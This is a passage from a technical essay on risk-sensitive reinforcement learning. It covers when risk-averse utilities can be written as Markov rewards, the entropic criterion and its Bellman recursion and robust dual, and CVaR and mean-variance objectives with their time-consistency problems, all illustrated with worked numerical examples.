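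For example, suppose an agent first receives 0 or 20, then chooses between a sure 5 and a coin flip that pays 11 or 0. The two cases lead to different states, and there is no discounting. In the state after 0, the designer sets the reward to √5 for the sure payment and to √11 or 0 for the flip. In the state after 20, the sure payment earns a reward of √25 − √20 ≈ 0.53, while the flip earns √31 − √20 or 0, with a mean of about 0.55. An agent that maximizes expected return then takes the sure payment after receiving 0 but the flip after receiving 20, as the square-root utility requires.

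Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed not to need, and because the same reward would produce different behaviour in another environment. This objection is fair for a table of rewards tied to particular states, but weaker for a rule that computes the reward from a running total, since the rule is the same in every environment.

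### Exponential utility as a reward with a variable discount

Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary between transitions, and Skalse and Abate do not. Because of this difference, exponential utility is a Markov reward in the first framework and cannot be one in the second. To see this, take a task without discounting in which rewards are never negative, and let

u(G) = 1 − exp(−βG), with β above 0.

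If the first transition pays x and the rest of the trajectory returns G′, then

u(x + G′) = 1 − exp(−βx) · exp(−βG′)

= [1 − exp(−βx)] + exp(−βx) · [1 − exp(−βG′)]

= [1 − exp(−βx)] + exp(−βx) · u(G′).

This is the recursion of Bowling and colleagues, with reward 1 − exp(−βx) and discount exp(−βx). Both depend only on the current payment x, and the discount lies between 0 and 1 because x is not negative.

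With β = 0.1, the sure 5 has a reward of 1 − exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.393. The gamble has an expected reward of ½[1 − exp(−1.1)] ≈ 0.334, so the agent takes the sure 5. Its certainty equivalent for the gamble is 4.06. Splitting the payment does not change the total. If the agent receives 2 and then 3, the rewards are 0.181 and 0.259, the second is discounted by a factor of 0.819, and the total is again 0.393.

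Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a discount can also represent a chance that the episode ends. Each payment x then ends the episode with probability 1 − exp(−βx), which equals the reward for that payment. The expected return is therefore the probability that some payment ends the episode. A large payment adds nothing once the episode has ended, so the agent prefers moderate payments on every trajectory to huge payments on a few.

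Among smooth utilities of an undiscounted total, only linear and exponential ones fit the recursion if payments can take any value in some range. The recursion requires u(x + y) = r(x) + γ(x)u(y) for all x and y. Differentiating with respect to y gives

u′(x + y) = γ(x)u′(y).

An extra payment x must therefore change the slope of u by the same factor whatever the total y from the other payments. Only constant and exponential slopes do this. A constant slope, for which the factor is 1, is the risk-neutral case. Of the four families that Skalse and Abate rule out, only exponential utility can be written as a reward when the discount is allowed to vary. Power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities still fail.

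A negative payment makes the discount exceed 1. For example, a cost of 5 at β = 0.1 multiplies the value of what follows by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues excludes discounts above 1, but memorylessness allows them. If the agent can go on incurring such costs forever, its utility falls without limit. Pitis's requirement of long-run discounting excludes this kind of case.

The original return must also be undiscounted. If the task discounts G′ by a constant g, the utility of the future contains exp(−βgG′) instead of exp(−βG′), which is an exponential utility with a smaller β. The two sides of the recursion would then need different utility functions u.

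### A variance penalty that requires memory

Bowling and colleagues discuss the mean-variance criterion, E[G] − λ Var(G), with a task of two steps. First the agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, and then it chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the chance is even and there is no discounting. The agent has four deterministic policies:

| Second reward | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
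|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − λ/4, and choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1. The second policy is better when λ is above 2. It gives up a reward of 1 in half of all runs to make the return certain. No randomized policy scores higher than the best deterministic policy.

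Above λ = 2, the best policy has to remember the first reward. If the state at the second step does not record it, no Markov reward can lead an agent that maximizes expected return to this policy, because the agent has the same best action after a 0 as after a 1. A reward could make the agent indifferent between the two actions, but the policy that scores −2 at λ = 3 would then have the same expected return under that reward.

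Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and propose including the first reward in the state. A designer could then give a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite and 0 otherwise, and the agent would learn the right policy.

The agent itself needs access to the first reward. If only the designer remembers it, each action earns ½ on average and the agent learns nothing useful from the bonus.

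### What adding the past to the state costs

One can make the same move in every case so far. In a tree-shaped environment, each state already contains the past, and adding the full history to the state turns any environment into such a tree. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore reply that risk aversion is not a counterexample, because the designer merely left information out of the state.

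For vNM preferences the reply is correct, but it changes the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues say that the hypothesis holds trivially if rewards can depend on history. The vNM theorem supplies the utility, and the reward only divides it across time steps. The stronger claim, that a signal based only on the latest transition can express any goal, is still false for most attitudes to risk.

Treating each reward history as a separate state also makes learning harder in practice. In a task of 20 steps with a reward of 0 or 1 at each, the agent can end with any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 reward sequences, and it learns nothing about one from its experience of another. Pitis proposes merging histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences over future policies. Merging can greatly reduce the number of states, but uncountably many may remain even when the environment itself has finitely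 many.

For a utility of the return, a single number can replace the history. In the 20-step task, that number is the agent's total reward so far, which has 21 possible values. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls such a running record of past reward the stock. Several algorithms for risk-sensitive objectives are also based on it. Without discounting, the paper's reward for a utility f is f(C′) − f(C), where C and C′ are the stock before and after the transition. This is the history-dependent reward of Bowling and colleagues, with the stock in place of the history.

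With a discount γ below 1, their stock is rescaled at every step, and the method works only for utilities that satisfy

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some constant α, which becomes the new discount. In tasks of limited length, the square root passes with α = √γ, about 0.95 when γ = 0.9. Exponential utility fails. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so the right degree of caution depends on how many steps have passed, and the stock does not record that. For these two utilities the situation is the reverse of the undiscounted case without memory, where the exponential was a reward and the square root was not. An agent that also kept count of the steps could handle both.

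Some risk-sensitive criteria cannot be written as a reward even with a complete memory. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward on the enlarged state is equivalent to an objective that is not an expected utility. Conditional value-at-risk is not an expected utility, because it violates Independence, and neither is the mean-variance criterion. At λ = 3, the mean-variance criterion scores a sure 0 at 0 and a coin flip between 0 and 2 at −2, so it ranks the sure 0 above the coin flip, which never yields less.

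Temporal γ-indifference is only part of the problem in the two-step task. Putting the first reward in the state makes the best policy learnable, but no reward on this enlarged state ranks every policy as the score does. Consider an agent that chooses 1 after a first reward of 0, and chooses 1 with probability ⅔ after a first reward of 1. Its return is 1 with probability ⅔ and 2 with probability ⅓, which gives a mean of 4/3, a variance of 2/9 and a score of 0.67 at λ = 3. This policy is a mixture of always choosing 1, which scores 0.75, and always choosing the opposite of the first reward, which scores 1, yet it scores lower than both. Under any reward on the enlarged state, the mixture's expected return lies between those of the two policies or equals both, so the mixture cannot rank below both.

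## Exponential utility and its recursive solution

Without discounting, exponential utility is the only curved utility that an agent can maximize without remembering past reward. Howard and Matheson (1972) built an early theory of risk in decision processes on this property, and their article, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave the field its name. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, report that "risk-sensitive" still often means exponential utility alone.

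### The entropic criterion

For β above 0, take the utility u(G) = −exp(−βG). Its coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals β at every level of return. Solving u(c) = E[u(G)] for c gives the certainty equivalent, which is the entropic criterion:

C(G) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)].

The same formula with β below 0 describes a risk-seeking agent. As β approaches 0, C(G) approaches the mean.

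A short expansion shows how the criterion treats small risks. For small β,

E[exp(−βG)] ≈ 1 − βE[G] + (β²/2)E[G²].

Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, the logarithm of this is about −βE[G] + (β²/2)(E[G²] − E[G]²). Dividing by −β gives

C(G) ≈ E[G] − (β/2)Var(G).

To this order, the entropic criterion is the mean-variance criterion with λ = β/2. The coin flip between 11 and 0 has a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 30.25, so we can compare the exact value with the approximation:

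| β | Exact value of the flip | Mean − (β/2) · variance | Choice against a sure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.94 | 7.01 | flip |
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | flip |
| 0.01 | 5.35 | 5.35 | flip |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | 3.99 | sure 5 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −9.63 | sure 5 |

The choice switches near β = 0.033, where the flip is worth exactly 5. At β = 1 the approximation is useless because it gives the flip a negative value, although the flip never pays less than 0. The exact value always lies between the worst and the best possible return and approaches the worst as β grows. The mean-variance criterion at λ = 3 ranks a sure 0 above a coin flip between 0 and 2, but the entropic criterion at the corresponding β = 6 values that flip at 0.12 and therefore ranks it above the sure 0.

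The exact criterion also depends on the shape of the distribution. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a sure 50 with a 5% chance of 1,000, which has the same mean. At β = 0.001, the gamble is worth about 26 under the mean-variance approximation and about 32 under the exact criterion. The exact value is higher because most of the gamble's variance comes from a rare win, which the exact criterion penalizes less than a rare loss of the same size.

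The unit of β is one over the unit of reward, so how cautious a given β makes the agent depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, an agent with a β of 0.01 per dollar values a coin flip between $100 and nothing at about $38.

### Why past reward drops out

Suppose the agent has already collected w. Since exp(−β(w + G)) = exp(−βw) · exp(−βG), and w is known,

C(w + G) = w + C(G).

Howard and Matheson start by assuming the "delta property", which means that adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by that amount, according to a summary of their article, *Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024).

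The same factorization leads to a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Let M(s) be the smallest mean of exp(−βG) that the agent can achieve from state s, where G counts only the rewards still to come. For β above 0, a smaller M means a larger certainty equivalent. The derivation takes three steps:

- Split the future return into the next reward and the rest, G = R + G′, so that exp(−βG) = exp(−βR) · exp(−βG′).
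- Fix the next state s′. The factor exp(−βR) is then known, and the smallest achievable mean of exp(−βG′) is M(s′).
- Average over next states and choose the best action.

The result is

M(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(−βR(s, a, s′)) · M(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and M = 1 once the task has ended. In terms of certainty equivalents, V(s) = −(1/β) ln M(s), the equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β(R + V(S′)))].

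The ordinary Bellman equation for expected return has E[R + V(S′)] in place of the logarithm.

In a two-step example with β = 0.1, the agent first picks a road. The left road gives a reward of 12 and leads to state X. The right road gives no reward and leads to X or Y with equal probability. In X the agent chooses between a sure 5 and the flip for 11 or 0, and in Y it receives 40.

We work backwards, starting with X. There, the sure 5 gives exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and the flip gives ½ + ½exp(−1.1) ≈ 0.666, so the agent takes the 5 and M(X) = 0.607. In Y, M(Y) = exp(−4) ≈ 0.018. The left road gives exp(−1.2) · 0.607 ≈ 0.183, a certainty equivalent of 17. The right road gives ½ · 0.607 + ½ · 0.018 ≈ 0.312, a certainty equivalent of 11.63, so the agent goes left. A risk-neutral agent would go right, since its expected returns are 17.5 on the left and 22.75 on the right.

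An agent that goes left reaches X with 12, and one that goes right reaches it with 0. The 12 multiplies both 0.607 and 0.666 by exp(−1.2), so the sure 5 is still the better choice. But an agent with square-root utility would have to remember which way it went.

The best action may still depend on the number of steps left, as it can for a risk-neutral agent. *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (Zhang, 2016) proves the recursion for nonnegative, undiscounted costs. In that setting, policies that remember the past or randomize do no better than deterministic policies that use only the current state and time step.

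The recursion works because the criterion has two properties. The shift property means that adding a known reward changes the criterion's value by exactly that reward. The tower property means that replacing each possible future by its certainty equivalent, then evaluating the lottery over those numbers, gives the same value. Of the two, the square-root certainty equivalent has only the tower property, and the mean-variance criterion has only the shift property. Risk measures usually have the shift property by definition. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits Kupper and Schachermayer with proving that, besides the mean, the entropic criterion is the only relevant risk measure that has the tower property and depends only on the distribution of outcomes.

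The drawback of ignoring the past is that the agent demands as much compensation for risk per flip over many independent flips as it does for one. At β = 0.1 it values one flip at 4.06 and 1,000 independent flips at 4,058. It would therefore rather have a sure 5,000 than the total of the 1,000 flips, even though that total averages 5,500 and falls below 5,000 in only about 0.2% of runs. Many people who would turn down one flip would accept a thousand.

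### Tasks without a fixed end

For tasks of finite duration, Howard and Matheson compute the recursion backwards from the last step. For processes that never end, they maximize the certainty equivalent per step. If the agent faces the same flip at every step, each step multiplies M by 0.666 at β = 0.1, and the certainty equivalent grows by 4.06. With several states and a fixed policy, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P(s′ | s) · exp(−βR) replaces 0.666. Howard and Matheson find the best policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving its action in each state.

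Other tasks end eventually, but at a random time. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) study the undiscounted return in such tasks, with both positive and negative rewards. They prove that one rule for choosing actions, used at every time step, is optimal whenever the best achievable value is finite.

The value can be infinite even when the mean is modest. Suppose every step costs 1 and the task continues after each step with probability 0.9. The average task lasts 10 steps, so the expected return is −10. Under the entropic criterion,

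M = exp(β) · (0.1 + 0.9M).

Each further step multiplies the exponentiated cost by exp(β) and the probability of getting that far by 0.9. The sum over all durations converges only if 0.9 · exp(β) is below 1, which means β must be below about 0.105. The certainty equivalent is about −30 at β = 0.1 and minus infinity at β = 0.11. If it is minus infinity for every available policy, the criterion cannot rank them.

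*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best policy may change over time once a discount is added, so discounting is not a simple fix.

### Choosing β

Few designers can say exactly which β they want, but *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) shows that the exact value often makes no difference. In a task with finitely many states, actions and steps, the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of β, called breakpoints, and stays the same between them. The choice between the sure 5 and the flip has one breakpoint, near 0.033. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 each breakpoint changes the action in only one state at one time step.

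Marthe and colleagues use this structure to compute the optimal policies for all values of β. A designer can then compare the policies by a more familiar measure, such as the probability that the return is at most some threshold T. The entropic criterion bounds this probability for every β above 0:

P(G ≤ T) ≤ exp(−β(C(G) − T)).

Minimizing the right side over policies and β therefore lowers the upper bound on the probability of a bad result, although the bound can be loose. For the flip at β = 0.1 and T = 0, the bound is 0.67 and the true probability is 0.5.

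### A worst case at a price

The entropic criterion has a second reading, in which the agent is risk-neutral but does not trust its model of the environment. This reading uses relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how far an altered distribution q is from the original distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p).

Relative entropy is 0 if q = p and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q allows an outcome that p rules out. For β above 0,

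C(G) = min_q { E_q[G] + (1/β) · KL(q‖p) }.

Imagine an adversary who changes the odds to lower the agent's expected return but has to pay for each change. The criterion equals the expected return under the altered odds plus the adversary's payment, at the adversary's best choice of q. To check this, let q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(−βG) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting q* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every q,

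E_q[G] + (1/β) · KL(q‖p) = C(G) + (1/β) · KL(q‖q*).

The last term is never negative and vanishes at q = q*, so the minimum is C(G).

For the flip at β = 0.1, the adversary cuts the chance of 11 from 50% to about 25%. This lowers the mean to 2.75 and adds a penalty of 1.31, for a total of 4.06. Making the 0 certain would lower the mean to 0 but raise the penalty to 6.93, which is a larger total. A larger β reduces the penalty for a given change in the probabilities and makes the agent more pessimistic. When β is negative, the minimum becomes a maximum, and the agent acts as if good outcomes were more likely than they are.

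Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* extends this result to tasks with many steps. The adversary now alters the transition probabilities at each step and incurs a penalty proportional to the relative entropy of each alteration. An agent that plans against this adversary has the same optimal action in every state as an agent with exponential utility. (Osogami's formulas use the risk parameter itself as the weight on relative entropy, but the weight should be one over the parameter.) *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) calls such problems "soft robust" because the adversary faces a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

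The formula also guarantees a minimum expected return when the model is wrong. If the true distribution of trajectories is q instead of p, the expected return is at least C(G) − KL(q‖p)/β. For instance, if the real chance of 11 is 40%, the relative entropy is about 0.02 and the guaranteed minimum at β = 0.1 is about 3.86, compared with an actual mean of 4.4. The guarantee doesn't cover events to which the model assigns zero probability, because the relative entropy is infinite if they can occur. For example, if a robot's model leaves out a locked door, a higher β doesn't protect the robot against it.

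A designer can also limit the adversary's relative entropy instead of penalizing it. Su and colleagues recommend one such criterion, entropic value at risk, which is the lowest mean the adversary can reach with relative entropy of at most ln(1/α). The designer sets α instead of β, and α does not depend on the units of reward. Computing the criterion requires maximizing C(G) + (1/β) ln α over β, which still relies mostly on the entropic recursion.

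### Learning from samples

The recursion assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but a learning agent must learn from sampled transitions. In the equation for V, the logarithm stands outside the expectation. The average of sampled logarithms is not the logarithm of the average, so sampled estimates are biased. The equation for M has no logarithm and allows unbiased estimates, but its values can be too small or too large to represent. At β = 1, a return of 200 gives exp(−200) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to 0, and a return of −200 gives a number too large for it to store.

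In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained neural networks to estimate M on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The estimates and gradients were almost zero in the risk-averse runs and orders of magnitude too large in the risk-seeking runs. Only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy. CartPole is deterministic, so these failures were numerical and unrelated to attitudes to risk.

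To fix this, Granados and Pacheco use a network that outputs ln M, and they rescale and clip the gradients. With these changes, all four settings produced optimal policies. On three simulated robots whose rewards were noisy in part of the space, the agent mostly avoided the noisy part and outperformed an earlier exponential method on every robot. Granados and Pacheco warn that their fixes may not always be enough and that β needs tuning for each task.

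Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have a related problem. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, derive a gradient in which each sampled run has the weight

−(1/β) · exp(−β(G − C(G))).

At β = 1, a run that returns 10 less than C(G) weighs about 22,000 times as much as one that returns exactly C(G). A few bad runs therefore dominate the estimate, which varies widely depending on whether the sample includes them. Risk aversion can also interfere with exploration, because random behaviour makes the return more variable. In a toy problem of Nass and colleagues, every risk-averse update made the agent's behaviour less random. Such an agent may settle on a policy before it has found a good one.

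### Risk-sensitive soft actor-critic

Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether the entropic criterion helps when the environment changes after training. They started from soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate Q-values. The algorithm also adds an entropy bonus to the reward to keep the choice of actions random.

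Enders and colleagues used a delivery problem on a 5 by 5 grid. Items appear at random and vanish after at most ten steps. The agent gains 15 for each item it brings to a target cell and loses 1 per move. They trained agents on one spatial distribution of items and tested them on that distribution and eleven others. They scored each agent by its improvement over a simple greedy rule, divided by the improvement of a risk-neutral agent trained on the test distribution.

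| Method | Share of the achievable gain under shift | Performance on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20% | baseline |
| Entropic criterion | up to 53% | better, unless β is too large |
| Random item locations mixed into training | about 60–80%, with at least 40% of locations random | better with a little noise, worse with a lot |
| Permanent entropy bonus | up to 60% | falls as the bonus grows |

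The entropic agent performed best under distribution shift at β = 2 (−2 in the notation of Enders and colleagues). At much larger values, training became unstable and performance collapsed. The entropic agent scored higher than the agent with an entropy bonus if performance on the training distribution counted for at least 37% of the overall score. For each setting, they trained with three random seeds and tested only the model that did best in validation, so the results give little evidence of how reliably a single training run succeeds.

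The rise from 20% to 53% does not confirm the robust dual, because the algorithm does not quite optimize the entropic criterion. Enders and colleagues first trained a critic on exponentiated values, but it was numerically unstable. Their working version learns ordinary Q-values and replaces the average over next states inside the logarithm with a single sampled next state. With only one next state, the logarithm undoes the exponential for the environment's randomness, and training then averages the results in the ordinary way. Only the average over the agent's own next actions remains inside the logarithm.

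For the flip between 11 and 0, this critic would be trained on targets of 11 and 0 and learn a value of 5.5 at any β, whereas the entropic criterion gives 0.35 at β = 2. The agent is averse to randomness in its own future actions but not in the environment, so the guarantee against altered dynamics does not apply to it. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that the single-sample target is biased and justify it by its performance in practice.

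## Tail averages and variance penalties

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and the mean-variance criterion are also popular, and are easier to explain than the entropic criterion. CVaR is the average return over an agent's worst runs, and the mean-variance criterion is the mean return minus a penalty for variance. Neither is an expected utility, and an agent that optimizes either one can end up abandoning its own plans.

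### The average of the worst runs

CVaR at level α is the average of the return G over the worst fraction α of outcomes. To estimate it at α = 0.1, a designer can simulate a policy 1,000 times and average the 100 lowest returns. CVaR equals the mean return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches 0.

For the coin flip between 11 and 0, the worst half of outcomes are all zeros, so the flip scores 0 at α = 0.5, while a sure 5 scores 5 at every level. Above 0.5, the worst fraction also contains some of the 11s, and the score is

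11(α − 0.5)/α = 11 − 5.5/α.

This exceeds 5 only when α is above 11/12, or about 0.92. At α = 0.9, the agent ignores only the best tenth of outcomes, but it still takes the sure 5 because the flip scores 4.89.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that gives CVaR without first locating the worst outcomes. They state it for losses. For returns it becomes

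CVaR(G) = max_c { c − (1/α) · E[max(c − G, 0)] }.

Here c is a threshold, and the score subtracts 1/α for every unit by which the return G falls short of c. Raising c by one unit adds 1 to the score and subtracts 1/α times the probability that G is below c. The score therefore rises with c until this probability reaches α, which puts the best c at the upper edge of the worst fraction α of returns. For the flip at α = 0.75, a threshold between 0 and 11 gives c − (c/2)/0.75 = c/3. The best threshold is 11, and the score is 11 − 5.5/0.75 ≈ 3.67.

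For a fixed c, the policy that maximizes this expression also maximizes E[min(G, c)], an expected utility in which reward counts in full up to c and any excess adds nothing. An algorithm can therefore try different values of c and, for each one, solve an expected-utility problem whose state includes a record of past reward.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also define an optimistic CVaR, the average over the best fraction of outcomes. They suggest it for problems such as the search for new algorithms, where one excellent solution is valuable and bad ones can be discarded. At α = 0.5, the flip's optimistic score is 11.

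### Coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it has four properties. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, give them in a form where higher scores are better:

- *Monotonicity*: a return that is at least as high as another in every possible case scores at least as high.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a sure amount to the return adds the same amount to the score.
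- *Positive homogeneity*: multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- *Superadditivity*: two returns received together score at least the sum of their separate scores.

Superadditivity means that the measure never penalizes diversification. Value-at-risk, an older measure that gives only the return at the edge of the worst fraction, lacks this property. Suppose two independent investments each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise break even. At the 5% level, each has a value-at-risk of 0, but together they have a value-at-risk of −100, because the chance of at least one loss is 7.84%. The CVaR is −80 for each and about −103 for both together, which is better than the sum of the separate values, −160. Rockafellar and Uryasev credit Pflug with the proof that CVaR is coherent.

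Every coherent score is the lowest mean return over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains those that multiply the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. As with the entropic criterion, we can imagine an adversary who changes the odds, but here the changes are capped rather than penalized. At α = 0.75, the adversary can raise the chance of 0 from 1/2 to 2/3, which lowers the flip's mean to 3.67. At α = 0.5, the adversary can make 0 certain.

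### CVaR and Independence

CVaR violates Independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can change how it ranks them. At α = 0.5, the sure 5 has a CVaR of 5 and the flip has a CVaR of 0, so CVaR prefers the sure 5. If each is mixed equally with a sure 0, the first mixture pays 0 or 5 with equal chance, and the second pays 0 with probability ¾ and 11 with probability ¼. The worst half of each mixture consists entirely of zeros, so they tie with a CVaR of 0.

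Mixing each option equally with a sure 11 reverses the preference. The mixture with the sure 5 pays 5 or 11 with equal chance, so its worst half averages 5. The mixture with the flip pays 0 with probability ¼ and 11 with probability ¾. Its worst half contains equal shares of 0 and 11, so it averages 5.5.

This reversal can make an agent change its plan. Suppose a coin is tossed, and on heads the agent receives 11 and the task ends. On tails it chooses between the sure 5 and the flip. Before the toss, at α = 0.5, planning to take the flip after tails scores 5.5, while planning to take the sure 5 scores 5, so the flip is the better plan. But if tails comes up and the agent applies the same criterion to the remaining choice, it takes the sure 5.

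Decision theorists call this time inconsistency. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the test as whether new information can change the agent's judgment of how risky one thing is relative to another.

### CVaR of the whole return or at each step

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) distinguishes three ways to use CVaR in a task with several steps. A precommitted agent evaluates the whole return once, at the start, and sticks to its plan. This is also called static CVaR. A fixed agent applies CVaR at the same level to the remaining return at every step. A nested agent works backwards and replaces each possible future by its CVaR before it evaluates the step that leads there:

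CVaR[R₀ + γ · CVaR[R₁ + γ · CVaR[R₂ + …]]].

In the coin-toss task, the nested agent values the flip after tails at 0, so a plan to take that flip is also worth 0 to the agent before the toss.

| Agent (α = 0.5) | Plan before the toss | Action after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | flip | flip |
| Fixed | flip | sure 5 |
| Nested | sure 5 | sure 5 |

Supporters of nested CVaR want plans that the agent will still follow later. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives two reasons for nesting: the optimal policy stays optimal as information arrives, and a dynamic programming equation is easy to write down.

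An example by Artzner and colleagues shows how strange the alternative can be. At α = 1%, they compare a sure payment of 1 with an asset that pays 2.5 in 1% of cases, 0 in 0.75%, and 10 otherwise. A coin toss first reveals some information about the asset. Whichever way the coin lands, the worst 1% of the asset's remaining outcomes averages 1. Before the toss, the worst 1% averages only 0.625, because it leaves out the payments of 10 that the worst 1% includes if the coin lands one way. An agent that reassesses the asset after the toss would therefore swap it for a sure 0.7 beforehand and regret the swap however the coin landed.

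Supporters of static CVaR reply that it has a clear meaning. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes it as the expected value of the worst runs, and warns that measuring risk step by step can be much more conservative and harder to interpret.

Nested CVaR is more cautious than static CVaR because its adversary can distort probabilities more. The static adversary can multiply the probability of a whole trajectory by at most 1/α, while the nested adversary can multiply by up to 1/α at each step, and so by up to 1/α² over two steps. At α = 0.1 this is a factor of 100. If a loss requires two successive events that each have a 10% chance, it has a 1% chance overall, but the nested agent treats it as certain. In an example in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

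The caution also accumulates over good bets. At α = 0.5, a nested agent values each flip at 0, so it also values 1,000 independent flips, one per step, at 0. It would rather have a sure 1 than a total that averages 5,500. Static CVaR at the same level values the total at about 5,361, so a precommitted agent prefers a thousand flips to a sure 5,000, even though it turns down one flip for a sure 5. The entropic agent with β = 0.1 would not make both choices.

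Nested CVaR also depends on when uncertainty resolves. At α = 0.5, a ¾ chance of 11 and a ¼ chance of 0 has a nested CVaR of 5.5 if a single draw decides the outcome. If the agent instead gets 0 only when two successive coin tosses both land tails, the return distribution is the same but the nested CVaR is 0. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies with the same return distribution, and so the same static CVaR of 0.41, but nested values of 0.33 and 0.36. People who compare these policies only by total reward cannot reveal a preference between them.

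The argument from consistency is also weaker than it looks, because a static plan is consistent if the level may change. In the coin-toss task, every outcome still possible after tails belongs to the worst half of the original outcomes, so the appropriate level is now 1. At that level, the flip scores 5.5 and beats the sure 5. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes precommitted CVaR as nested CVaR with a level that depends on events. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) credits a theorem to this effect to Godin (2016), but adds that the sequence of levels is hard to derive.

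*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs nested risk measures under which that policy is time consistent. Time consistency alone therefore rules out very little. The disagreement is over whether the tail level should stay the same for each step or for the whole run.

Nesting also doesn't guarantee that every optimal plan stays optimal. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that consistent preferences ensure a time-consistent policy only if the optimal policy is unique. Suppose heads pays 0 instead of 11. The nested agent at α = 0.5 then values both plans at 0 before the toss, so planning to take the flip is optimal at that point, but taking it is no longer optimal after tails.

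### The mean-variance criterion

The mean-variance criterion, E[G] − λ Var(G), penalizes returns above the mean as well as those below it. An even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 25λ, while a sure 0 scores 0. The criterion is therefore not monotone, since with λ above 0.2 it ranks the sure 0 above a gamble that never yields less and yields 10 half the time.

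Making λ smaller only moves the problem to larger returns. An even chance of a return of 0 or x scores x/2 − λx²/4. The score rises until x = 1/λ, then falls, and is negative once x exceeds 2/λ.

In tasks with several steps, the criterion can favour plans in which the agent does badly on purpose. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. The two-step task, in which the first reward is 0 or 1 by chance and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1, shows a mild case. At λ = 3, the best plan is to turn down the second reward after receiving the first. This plan is also time-inconsistent. Once the agent has the first reward, it chooses between a certain 1 and a certain 0. Neither has any variance, so the criterion applied afresh favours the 1.

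A variance penalty can lower an agent's score even when its rewards contain no noise. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a task that jumps at random between two states, with a fixed reward for each action in each state. The obviously optimal policy has a variance of 9T over T steps because its rewards differ between the two states. A worse policy has a variance of 4T, so it scores higher when λ is large enough.

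Variance penalties can still be useful in practice. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), a penalty coefficient of 0.1 cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500 in a small grid world with a hazardous region, while the mean stayed at roughly 35 to 40. But under the objective E[G] − 0.1 · Var(G), the penalty for this improved policy would be about 50, which is more than its mean return, so the policy would rank below a sure return of 0.

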